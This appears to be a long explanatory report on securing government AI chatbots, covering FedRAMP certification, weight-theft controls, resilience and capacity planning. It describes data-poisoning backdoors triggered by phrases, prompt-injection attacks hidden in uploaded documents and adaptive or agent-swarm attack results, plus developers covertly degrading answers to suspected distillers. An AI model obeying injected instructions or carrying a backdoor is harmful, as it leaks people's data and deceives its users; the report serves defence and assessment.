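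ChatGPT Enterprise joined the list in September 2025, with a plan to reach the Low level by early November. OpenAI announced a 20x Moderate authorization on 27 April 2026. The higher level and a government shutdown that lasted until mid-November may explain some of the delay, but the service still took much longer than two months to reach the level most agencies want, despite qualifying for priority. Agencies can inspect the evidence in OpenAI's trust portal and see which features are in scope and which security tasks fall to the customer. OpenAI plans to add more features through change notices.

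OpenAI's authorization counts as a pilot Class C certification because the company earned it before the Consolidated Rules came out. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, received the first full Class C certification under those rules. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported this on 3 November, about nine weeks after FedRAMP opened applications. The General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture can use Perplexity's service, which includes live web search. Class C therefore doesn't seem to require the limit in the certified version of ChatGPT, which searches only stored copies of web pages.

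By then, FedRAMP had also granted seven full Class A certifications. Google's Gemini for Government was among 12 services with pilot Class B certifications, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process. FedRAMP said on its blog that agencies already used the pilot products widely, but admitted that it lacked the data to show this. It is therefore hard to tell yet whether 20x has brought AI into many more offices or mainly sped up certification.

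### Proposals for Class D and encryption

FedRAMP has not yet opened 20x to Class D, the class intended for work where a security failure could cause catastrophic harm, including deaths. For now, a developer can get Class D certification only through Rev5, with an agency sponsor.

In September 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* outlined a pilot with at most ten participants. FedRAMP proposed that a Class D service should first hold Class C for six months without corrective action, run on a Class D cloud and give agencies more help reviewing its evidence. FedRAMP expected few commercial companies to make the investment.

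A more detailed proposal followed on 15 October. According to Lazarus Alliance, a firm that sells compliance services, FedRAMP would also allow a Class C cloud and waive the six-month wait for the pilot. Participants would still need a full Class C certification. Perplexity already has one, but OpenAI would first have to turn its pilot certification into a full one. FedRAMP has since postponed the pilot to January 2027 and expects to announce a new timetable by mid-December.

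The day before the Class D proposal, FedRAMP proposed updates to its rules on cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that carries out encryption. Under the existing rules in *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), a provider lists its modules and records whether each has passed NIST's validation programme or is an update of one that has. Earlier in October, FedRAMP had clarified that a new algorithm added in such an update isn't covered by the original module's validation.

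These records matter more under the Consolidated Rules, because FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive. It expects validated encryption only for sensitive data. An agency that puts claimants' files into a chatbot should therefore check that validated modules protect the stored conversations, rather than assume so because the service is certified.

### Why the agency must still decide

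The switch from "authorization" to "certification" was an attempt to clear up an old misunderstanding. FedRAMP found that far too many people, inside and outside government, thought its authorization meant that the whole federal government had accepted the risk of using a service. FedRAMP examines the service as the provider offers it, but each agency decides what data to put in, which staff may use it and what to connect it to.

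For the letter assistant, the benefits agency would review the certification package and then document the controls it is responsible for. It might limit each caseworker to their own claimants, delete conversations after 30 days and require a person to read every letter before it goes out. The authorizing official would accept or reject the risk of the whole system, including those choices. OpenAI says use of its certified products is subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions.

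FedRAMP's guidance supports HHS's determination that ChatGPT was not a FISMA-reportable system. FedRAMP usually considers a commercial cloud service to be a component that a federal system uses. The service becomes a federal system only if the government builds it or explicitly contracts for a provider to operate it on the government's behalf. HHS must still account for ChatGPT's risks wherever one of the department's own systems relies on it.

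The Department of Veterans Affairs took a similar position in its July 2026 memorandum, which lets companies bid for and win contracts without certification. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Zack Schwartz, the official who signed the memorandum, wanted to avoid "unnecessary delays in the procurement of critical systems and services". The policy suits a developer that follows FedRAMP's advice not to attempt Class C without a contract, because the developer can win the work before paying for certification. However, the department's own security review could mean a long wait before anyone can use the product.

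### Does certification stop at the hosting?

A certified chatbot could still invent a benefits rule or write worse letters to claimants whose English is poor. Brian Conrad has said that FedRAMP's reviewers don't test for such faults, and that is still largely true under the newer rules. None of the five criteria for prioritising AI services concerns the accuracy or fairness of a model's answers. The new indicators that FedRAMP outlined for Class D in September don't address these either; they cover support for agencies' reviews, automation, availability and foreign ownership.

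FedRAMP's requirements extend beyond the data centre to staff training and to weaknesses of any kind in the service. They can also cover a model's behaviour when that behaviour endangers data. For example, a claimant might upload a document with hidden instructions that make the assistant reveal another claimant's file. A careful assessor should treat this as a vulnerability, because it threatens the confidentiality of federal data. If the assistant instead tells a claimant the wrong deadline for an appeal, the claimant may lose money, but FedRAMP's rules on reportable incidents probably wouldn't apply, because no information has leaked and nobody has tampered with a record.

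FedRAMP's defenders can reply that Congress and OMB gave it the job of making security assessments reusable, not of judging a model's answers. An assessment of answers would be much harder to reuse. The same model might summarise press releases at one agency and help decide disability claims at another, and an error rate tolerable for the summaries could be unacceptable for the claims. Adding a general test of behaviour would also slow a process that FedRAMP has spent two years trying to speed up.

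That is a good argument against expanding FedRAMP, but it leaves the risk with the agency. If officials could mistake a security finding for government-wide acceptance of risk, some will probably mistake it for proof that the model gives reliable answers. Developers can add AI-specific controls to the model, but the agency also has to test the model on its own work. Before authorizing the letter assistant, for instance, the agency could run a few hundred closed cases through it and have experienced caseworkers compare the drafts with the letters staff sent. It would need to repeat the test when the developer gives notice of a new model.

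## Securing the model itself

FedRAMP certification may not cover the training cluster that holds a developer's original weights, so a thief could copy them from there. Attackers can also publish web pages that end up in a model's training data, hide instructions in a document the model will read, or open an account and train a rival model on its answers. Logins and encryption do little against these attacks because they require only the access that any member of the public or paying customer has.

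### Stolen weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train it further to remove its safeguards. The developer has no way to recall a stolen model, whereas it can replace a stolen password within minutes.

An assessor should start by finding out where the weights are. A hosted model has working copies on the training cluster and at the cloud host, and there may also be backups and older versions. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers would probably end up keeping them only in data centres.

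Ordinary security controls can provide much of the protection that model weights need if developers apply them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers protect unreleased weights with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk, or a comparable standard such as the high baseline in SP 800-53. The letter assistant has only a moderate baseline because the benefits agency rates the harm from losing its own information, not the developer's.

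Suppose the developer of the assistant's model wants to show that nobody can walk off with the weights. It could use these SP 800-53 controls, where a number in brackets marks an add-on to the main control:

| How the weights could leave | Control | What the developer does | How an assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies a stored file | SC-28(1), encryption of stored information | Names "model weights" as covered information and encrypts every copy | Traces all the copies and finds out who can obtain the keys |
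| An employee exports them | AC-6, least privilege, and AC-3(2), dual authorization | Limits access to a few accounts and makes two people approve any export | Asks one authorised engineer to attempt an export alone |
| An intruder runs a program on the servers | SI-7(15), code authentication | Allows only signed programs to run | Tries to start a harmless unsigned program |
| The files go out over the network | SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Caps outgoing traffic and sets alarms for large transfers | Sends out a large dummy file and times the response |

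None of NIST's baselines includes dual authorization or exfiltration prevention, so a developer can meet even the high baseline without either. An official who wants these controls has to ask for them.

A cap on outbound traffic slows the theft of model weights without blocking normal use, because the weights are far larger than written answers. If a model fills one terabyte, copying it out at 100 kilobytes a second would take nearly four months, which gives staff time to notice. A busy service needs a higher limit, so the developer has to base the cap on its real traffic, and the assessor has to ask how the developer chose the number.

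With an open-weight model, the assessor has a different and simpler job. The assessor can check whether the cryptographic fingerprint of the agency's copy matches the one the developer published. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

### Poisoned training data

Foundation models learn from more text than anyone could read, and most of it comes from the public web. An attacker who plants documents there may be able to give the model a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, which triggers behavior the attacker chose. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase.

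Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The larger models generally got proportionally more text. The team added to each training set 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

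The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team found a similar pattern when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether a given number of poisoned examples succeeded.

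These results suggest poisoning is easier than people had thought, but they don't show that it could work on a commercial model. Developers train models further after the first stage to make them helpful and safe, and the team didn't test whether its backdoors would survive that. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that made the letter assistant quietly lower certain claimants' payments might need many more documents.

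The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. Much earlier research looked at narrow sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) instead tracked text planted across many web pages as it passed through crawling, extraction and filtering, and concluded that attackers can also poison training data this way.

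Developers can remove suspicious documents before training, limit their influence during training, or look for backdoors afterwards, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Filtering alone may not be enough, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data. Checking for backdoors after training requires access to the weights, so an agency that rents a hosted model depends on the developer to do it, while an agency with an open-weight model can do it itself.

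The most demanding controls are in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for models that states would try hardest to steal or sabotage. The draft would require developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it had passed automated screening and human review. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

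An assessor can't prove that a model has no backdoor, but can test how carefully the developer handles data. For example, the assessor can pick training files at random and ask where each came from, when the developer collected it and whether its fingerprint still matches. The assessor can also put harmless marked documents into the staging area and see whether the screening catches them.

The benefits agency has an easier task with the 5,000 old letters it might use for fine-tuning, because it knows who wrote them and can restrict who adds to them. But it shouldn't assume that thousands of genuine letters would offset a small batch of false ones.

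### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in material that the model will process, hoping that the model will follow them instead of the user's. Models don't reliably separate the user's request from commands in a web page, email or uploaded file. The letter assistant may therefore follow commands in a claimant's document even when the encryption and multi-factor login work as intended.

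Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and many add filters or special wording around untrusted text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences, including some meant to stop users from bypassing a model's own safety rules. Most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that mark or repeat trusted text had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but they let through over 95% of the adapted ones.

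The team did not tightly limit computing power, because it wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much an attacker would have to spend. Still, the results show officials that a defence's score against a fixed list of old attacks is very weak evidence of how it will hold up against someone who studies it.

A public competition gives a better idea of what people can do by hand. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate per attempt, contestants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.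 They had help that a real attacker would often lack, such as a view of the conversation before their text was inserted.

The contest has since become a regular event, run with the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's AI standards centre, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026. Models have also improved, and fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

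In November 2026, however, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind) reported tests with a stronger attacker. It consisted of 16 AI agents, working in pairs, that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, held out in 87% of scenarios for the first 150 attempts and in 66% for all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 10%, and three Chinese open-weight models in 1% each. The results depended heavily on the attacker's ability. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon held out in every scenario for 150 attempts.

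The figures describe the Gemini models alone, not a complete product, because the researchers had switched off Google's filters and other defences outside the models. The attackers' goals were irrelevant actions rather than plainly harmful ones, which a model might refuse for other reasons. In a smaller test on an older model with Google's outside defences switched on, the agents still broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

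Dziemian and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues both conclude that training the model isn't enough and that developers also need defences in the surrounding system. For the letter assistant, the most useful defence is an ordinary control that lets it open only the file of the claimant whose case the caseworker is handling. A hidden instruction to open another file will then fail even when the model follows it. The integrator can also stop the assistant from sending messages or changing payments on its own.

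A successful attack may leave the letter looking normal, so a caseworker who reads every letter may still miss it. The agency also needs a log of every file the assistant opened and every action it tried to take.

To check this, an assessor can upload documents containing harmless hidden instructions, such as a request to open a dummy file, and change the instructions after each failed attempt. The access system should refuse the request, and the log should record it, whatever the model does. When a developer supplies its own test results, the assessor should ask how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt, and which defences were running.

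### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a security problem when a rival does it without permission, because the rival can gain much of a model's ability without its weights and at a fraction of the cost.

Lawfare, a national security publication, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that they had been targets. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries.

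On 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly got around regional blocks by using resellers known as transfer stations, and spread their requests across many accounts and cloud services.

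China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears.

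The commerce ministry had made a similar case in July, after American accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the ministry's statement, points out in its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the ministry denied any distillation of American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The second argument is a reasonable point about double standards, but it doesn't support the denial or address the allegation that the companies used disguised accounts to break the developers' terms.

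The American case also has weak points. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese government is aware of the distillation but offer no direct evidence. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right because Anthropic didn't release it until September 2025. This error is a reason to be careful with the claims about specific models, but it doesn't disprove the wider allegation, which fits what the developers had reported earlier.

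The three agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with each other and with cloud platforms, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. A suspicious account might reach its maximum usage on its first day or use far more than its subscription normally supports. An assessor could open several test accounts with the same payment details, send a burst of similar questions and see whether the developer notices.

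Altering answers creates a risk for honest customers. SecureWorld explains that the developer would give suspected distillers less thorough reasoning without telling them, since a warning would help them avoid detection. A benefits agency that opened a new account and drafted 200,000 annual letters overnight might look like a distiller. If the developer gave it worse answers, claimants would get worse letters and nobody at the agency would know why. The agency should tell the developer what volume to expect and get a written promise that the developer will not degrade its service without notice.

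### What NIST has finished

NIST has three sets of guidance that bear on these threats, but it has finished only one of them.

| Guidance | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of generative AI and other powerful models | Final since 26 July 2024 |
| SP 800-53 control overlays for AI | Which security controls to use for different kinds of AI system, and how | In development, with an outline for one kind |
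| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Securing AI systems, defending with AI, and resisting attacks that use AI | Preliminary draft from December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments |

Readers may need to search for these documents under two names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so NIST now calls the second project COSIS instead of COSAiS, and the third the Cyber SI Profile. NIST has not changed older documents.

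**The secure-development profile.** NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds AI-specific practices to SP 800-218, its general framework for writing secure software. The profile is voluntary, and since OMB ended the government-wide attestation on secure development in January 2026, an agency that wants a developer to follow it has to ask for it in the contract.

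An overlay is a ready-made set of changes to a baseline for a particular type of system. NIST plans five in its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, covering generative assistants, predictive systems, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project extends to training data and model weights, which would fill much of the gap in the existing baselines. So far, NIST has published only a concept paper and an annotated outline, and the outline covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, not chatbots. For the developers' overlay, NIST has suggested a mapping between SP 800-53 controls and the practices in SP 800-218A, but marked the resources for it as pending.

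Until that mapping exists, each developer has to make its own mapping, like the table for stolen weights. Two developers can choose different controls for the same threat, and an official comparing them will have to work out whether the differences matter.

**The Cyber AI Profile** applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, so it is organised by security outcome rather than by individual control. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) opened the preliminary draft for comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online sessions on it in April and May. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* gives no date for the final version. A developer can use the draft to look for gaps in its security programme, but an agency that puts it into a contract should name the exact draft, because the text may change.

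### RAND's five levels of weight security

NIST's controls describe safeguards but don't specify how capable an attacker they must stop. A developer might encrypt its weights well enough to stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a developer could probably withstand.

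| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

The levels are based on a study of how attackers could steal model weights. The study identified 38 routes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The researchers estimated how feasible each route would be for attackers of different strength.

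Even SL5 would leave a developer's methods exposed if it protected only files, because an employee can explain a better way to train a model in a short conversation without copying anything. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this kind of knowledge and therefore proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting it.

It is hard to tell which level the leading developers meet. The speaker in *Security* said this was "not publicly stated anywhere" and could offer only a personal estimate. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had placed Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 security standard, part of its own scale, which is aimed at criminal groups and similar attackers rather than the most capable states. All developers still seem to be some way from SL5. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard wants to make it possible for developers to reach that level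 by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer.

Neither FedRAMP nor the SP 800-53 baselines require any of RAND's security levels. Congress has told the Pentagon to develop a security framework that covers model weights, and the United Kingdom's AI security code and the European Union's code of practice both address protecting the model. Because a certification alone doesn't establish that a model is protected from theft, a civilian agency concerned about theft can ask the developer which attackers its security is meant to stop and who outside the company has tested it.

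### What strict security costs

The draft SL5 standard gives the clearest picture of what it might take to stop a determined state. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network with no connection to the outside world, each housed in a single building. Every program would have to be tested and digitally signed before it ran there. Staff would be thoroughly vetted and could not work alone in the most sensitive areas.

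These measures would slow research. Engineers who change their training code several times a day would have to wait for testing and approval each time. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical drives, and the draft concedes that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Some of the hardware doesn't exist yet. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to keep their memory isolated, whereas the draft calls for the AI chip to protect itself. A developer that adopted all of these measures could fall behind a competitor that didn't, and might then have less money for safety work.

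Weak security can do even more harm if a state steals the model. That state would skip years of research and spending, and could use the model for hacking or to speed up its own AI programme. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach SL5, the top level, and warns that AI will also make less well-resourced attackers more dangerous. He has a good argument for starting early, because developers can't add secure buildings and redesigned chips at short notice. The task force takes a middle position on timing. It wants developers to prepare now so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, without working under all its restrictions until then.

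If rivals can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by training on answers they buy from it, a developer gains less from securing the weights of a model it already sells to everyone. This doesn't apply to a model kept for internal use, since outsiders can't query it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best model is worth more inside the company than on sale. Strict security makes the most sense for such a company, but the delays would also do the most damage there because they would slow the research the model is used for.

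The draft's design would complicate sales to government because an agency couldn't reach a model inside an isolated network through an ordinary commercial cloud. The developer would have to put another copy somewhere less secure, build a protected site for the agency's staff to use, or offer the government a less valuable model.

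## Planning for outages, demand and model changes

An agency can lose access to its chatbot even when the developer keeps the model's weights safe from theft, because servers fail, too many people log in at once, or the developer retires a model the agency has tested. Resilience is the ability to keep working through such problems or recover from them quickly. Scalability is the ability to handle more work without slowing down or turning users away. An official can check either one only after putting numbers on it, such as how many hours of downtime the agency will accept or how many requests arrive in the busiest minute.

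### How long the agency can wait

NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* defines three measures:

- Maximum tolerable downtime is the longest interruption to its work that the agency will accept.
- The recovery time objective is how long a system can stay down before the effect on that work becomes unacceptable.
- The recovery point objective is the moment before the failure to which the agency must be able to restore its data. It determines how much recent work the agency can lose.

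Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency can write urgent letters themselves for two working days before claimants start missing deadlines. Once the letter assistant is back, they need half a day to clear the backlog, so the agency must restore it within one and a half working days. If the agency backs up draft letters every night, it could lose a full day's drafts in a failure. If that is too many to lose, it needs more frequent backups.

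NIST bases recovery plans on a system's availability rating, and the letter assistant's rating is low. NIST recommends considering duplicate systems only where the rating is high, because they are expensive. But the low rating assumes that staff can do the work without the assistant. If the agency later cuts caseworker jobs because the assistant saves time, it should rate availability again.

### Controls and service agreements

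SP 800-53 has a family of controls for contingency planning. FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning (CP)* lists the certification classes that require each one under Rev5.

| What the provider must do | Control | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Write a recovery plan with objectives and named staff | CP-2 | B, C, D |
| Test the plan | CP-4 | B, C, D |
| Back up data, system settings and documentation | CP-9 | B, C, D |
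| Test that the backups are readable and intact | CP-9(1) | C, D |
| Arrange a second processing site, away from the first | CP-7 and CP-7(1) | C, D |
| Plan to resume important work within a set time | CP-2(3) | C, D |
| Plan enough capacity for an emergency | CP-2(2) | D |
| Coordinate the plan with those of outside providers | CP-2(7) | None |

A Class C provider can therefore meet its baseline without planning emergency capacity or checking that its cloud host's recovery plan fits its own.

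A useful backup test for the letter assistant would be to restore the prompts, filter settings and a sample of drafts to a clean system and record how long it takes. The agency can't back up a hosted model because it never has the weights.

For the time limit in CP-2(3), FedRAMP refers to the service-level agreement, the contract in which a provider promises a standard of service. These agreements often promise a percentage of uptime instead of a recovery time. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, reports that Microsoft promises 99.9% monthly uptime for Azure OpenAI. Customers can claim back 10% of the month's charge after about 43 minutes of downtime and 25% after 7 hours and 12 minutes. An agency paying $40,000 a month could claim $4,000 for a one-hour outage and $10,000 for a day-long one. This gives Microsoft a reason to prevent outages, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will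 be back within a day and a half, which the agency would have to negotiate separately. The agency should also open a support case during the outage, since Redress Compliance warns that a claim without one will probably fail.

### Working out downtime

A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.9% uptime can be down for almost nine of them. The total grows when one service depends on another. If a chatbot works only when both the model and the cloud host are running, and each has 99.9% uptime, the calculation is:

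0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998, or about 17.5 hours of downtime a year.

The letter assistant also depends on the integrator's product and the agency's login system. If each of the four services is available 99.9% of the time, the expected downtime is about 35 hours a year.

Alternatives have the opposite effect. If the agency can use either of two models, it loses service only when both fail together:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or about 32 seconds of downtime a year.

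The 32-second figure depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the agency switches models instantly. If the first model fails ten times a year and each switch takes five minutes, the agency loses 50 minutes a year. Switching takes even longer if the agency waits for the developer to announce a problem. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) records a 35-minute outage on 4 February, with the first public notice coming 19 minutes after it began. The agency should have its own software send a test request every minute or so and switch after several failures.

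The calculation also assumes that the two models fail independently. If both depend on one login system with 99.9% uptime, expected downtime rises from 32 seconds to about 8 hours and 46 minutes a year, nearly all of it from the login system.

### When the fallback fails too

A second model from the same developer may not help much during an outage. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic's newest models, from the large Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5, had problems at the same time for 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to the outage-tracking site IsAIDownNow (*Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026). A separate government product can also fail along with the others. Pingoru's *Elevated errors across Claude Models* (2026) lists Claude for Government among the services affected by a longer outage in May.

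An agency with access to both Claude and ChatGPT, which come from different suppliers, could have kept working throughout 23 November. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had trouble between 15:50 and 16:39 UTC, more than four hours after Claude had recovered.

It might have lost both on the morning of 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, all had problems. Walker (2026) called this unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. In *AI* (2026), Duke University's status log for its users, staff confirmed a fault at OpenAI and then added that Claude was having trouble too. Grok's outage was the longest, at 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

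Claude was already failing when OpenAI's first fault began, and that fault lasted 34 minutes. Two independent services with 99.9% uptime would take about 65 years, on average, to accumulate 34 minutes of simultaneous downtime. The overlap doesn't prove a shared cause, because the faults didn't cut off every user and the services' real uptime may be below 99.9%. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a link.

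Rival developers can depend on the same data centre. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Earlier in the year, MindStudio, a software company, reported that Anthropic had taken capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. An official choosing a fallback should ask where each model runs, which cloud and network it depends on, and how users sign in.

A second region in the same cloud provides only some protection. Azure Government offers data-zone deployments across two regions, in Arizona and Virginia, but Microsoft warns that with the pay-per-token version, a fault in the primary region affects all traffic first sent there. Microsoft also told customers planning for disasters that some models were available in only one region. The network connecting regions can also fail. OpenAI traced one outage to an infrastructure provider whose maintenance system had accidentally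 extended routine work to extra network devices. This removed routes that carried traffic and disrupted connections within and between regions.

### Capacity at the busiest time

To users, a capacity shortage can look the same as a broken server. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 14 July it accidentally concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on a small part of its available capacity. For about 40 minutes, some users couldn't load the site or sign in.

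To estimate what it needs, an agency can multiply its active users by their requests and the length of each request. Suppose it has 20,000 staff, and 10% of them are active at the busiest time. Each makes two requests a minute, and each request uses 3,000 tokens, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes:

20,000 × 10% × 2 × 3,000 = 12 million tokens a minute.

If each request has 2,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the agency needs 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute. The table compares these rates with the limits Microsoft publishes for Azure Government and those in Anthropic's *Rate limits* for the highest standard tier of its own API.

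| Service and model | Limit per minute | Share of the agency's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Government, GPT-5.1, default | 300,000 tokens | 2.5% |
| Azure Government, GPT-5.1, enterprise | 1 million tokens | 8% |
| Azure Government, GPT-4o, enterprise | 10 million tokens | 83% |
| Anthropic API, Claude Fable 5.x | 4 million input, 800,000 output | 40% |
| Anthropic API, Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 million input, 2 million output | 100% |

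At the enterprise limit for GPT-5.1, only about 170 of the 2,000 active staff could work at that pace. Customers can ask Microsoft for a higher limit. Microsoft also applies its limits separately in each region, so the agency could double its allowance by using two regions. But if it needs both on a normal morning, neither will have room for the other's traffic during an outage.

The limit for Opus 5.5 exactly matches the agency's needs, leaving no room for a busier day. Anthropic doesn't count input read from a cache toward the limit, so reusing standard instructions would free some capacity. But attaching a claimant's 10,000-token file to every request would raise the peak from 12 million tokens to 52 million. If a customer on this tier spends $200,000 in a calendar month, Anthropic also pauses access until the next month, unless the customer gets a higher limit first.

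Anthropic describes its usage limits as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums", so even an agency well below its limit may have to wait when demand is high. Developers can badly underestimate demand. MindStudio quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company planned for tenfold annual growth but saw 80-fold annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026. Before the Colossus deal, Anthropic's highest standard tier allowed only 2 million input tokens a minute for Opus models.

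Agencies that can't wait can pay to reserve capacity. On Azure Government, Microsoft guarantees throughput for reserved deployments but not for pay-per-token ones. Customers buy reserved capacity in units, and newer models can need far more of them. According to Redress Compliance, processing 150,000 input tokens a minute takes 35 units for GPT-5 and 125 for GPT-5.5. If the requirement grows in proportion, the agency's 10 million input tokens a minute would take about 2,300 units on GPT-5 and 8,300 on GPT-5.5.

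The number of units an agency needs also depends on its mix of input and output tokens. Microsoft recommends testing a small deployment with the customer's real prompts. In its own application, Microsoft found that 25 units of GPT-4o handled 62,500 input and 50,000 output tokens a minute. An agency should repeat the test before it changes models, because the new model may run too slowly on the capacity it has already bought.

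### Why a new model is a security event

An official authorizes the letter assistant based on tests of a particular model with particular prompts and filters. A new model may not follow a prompt that the old one followed, or may word a forbidden answer in a way that the filter misses. It may also be easier to attack. Google DeepMind, for example, found Gemini 3.8 Flash far less resistant to hidden instructions than Gemini 4 Argon. An agency that switches to a smaller model during an outage, even for an hour, could lose much of its protection.

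Changes to the API can stop the assistant working. Many developers set the temperature parameter, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if a request changes temperature from its default. If the integrator had lowered the temperature to make letters more consistent, every request would fail after a move from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5.

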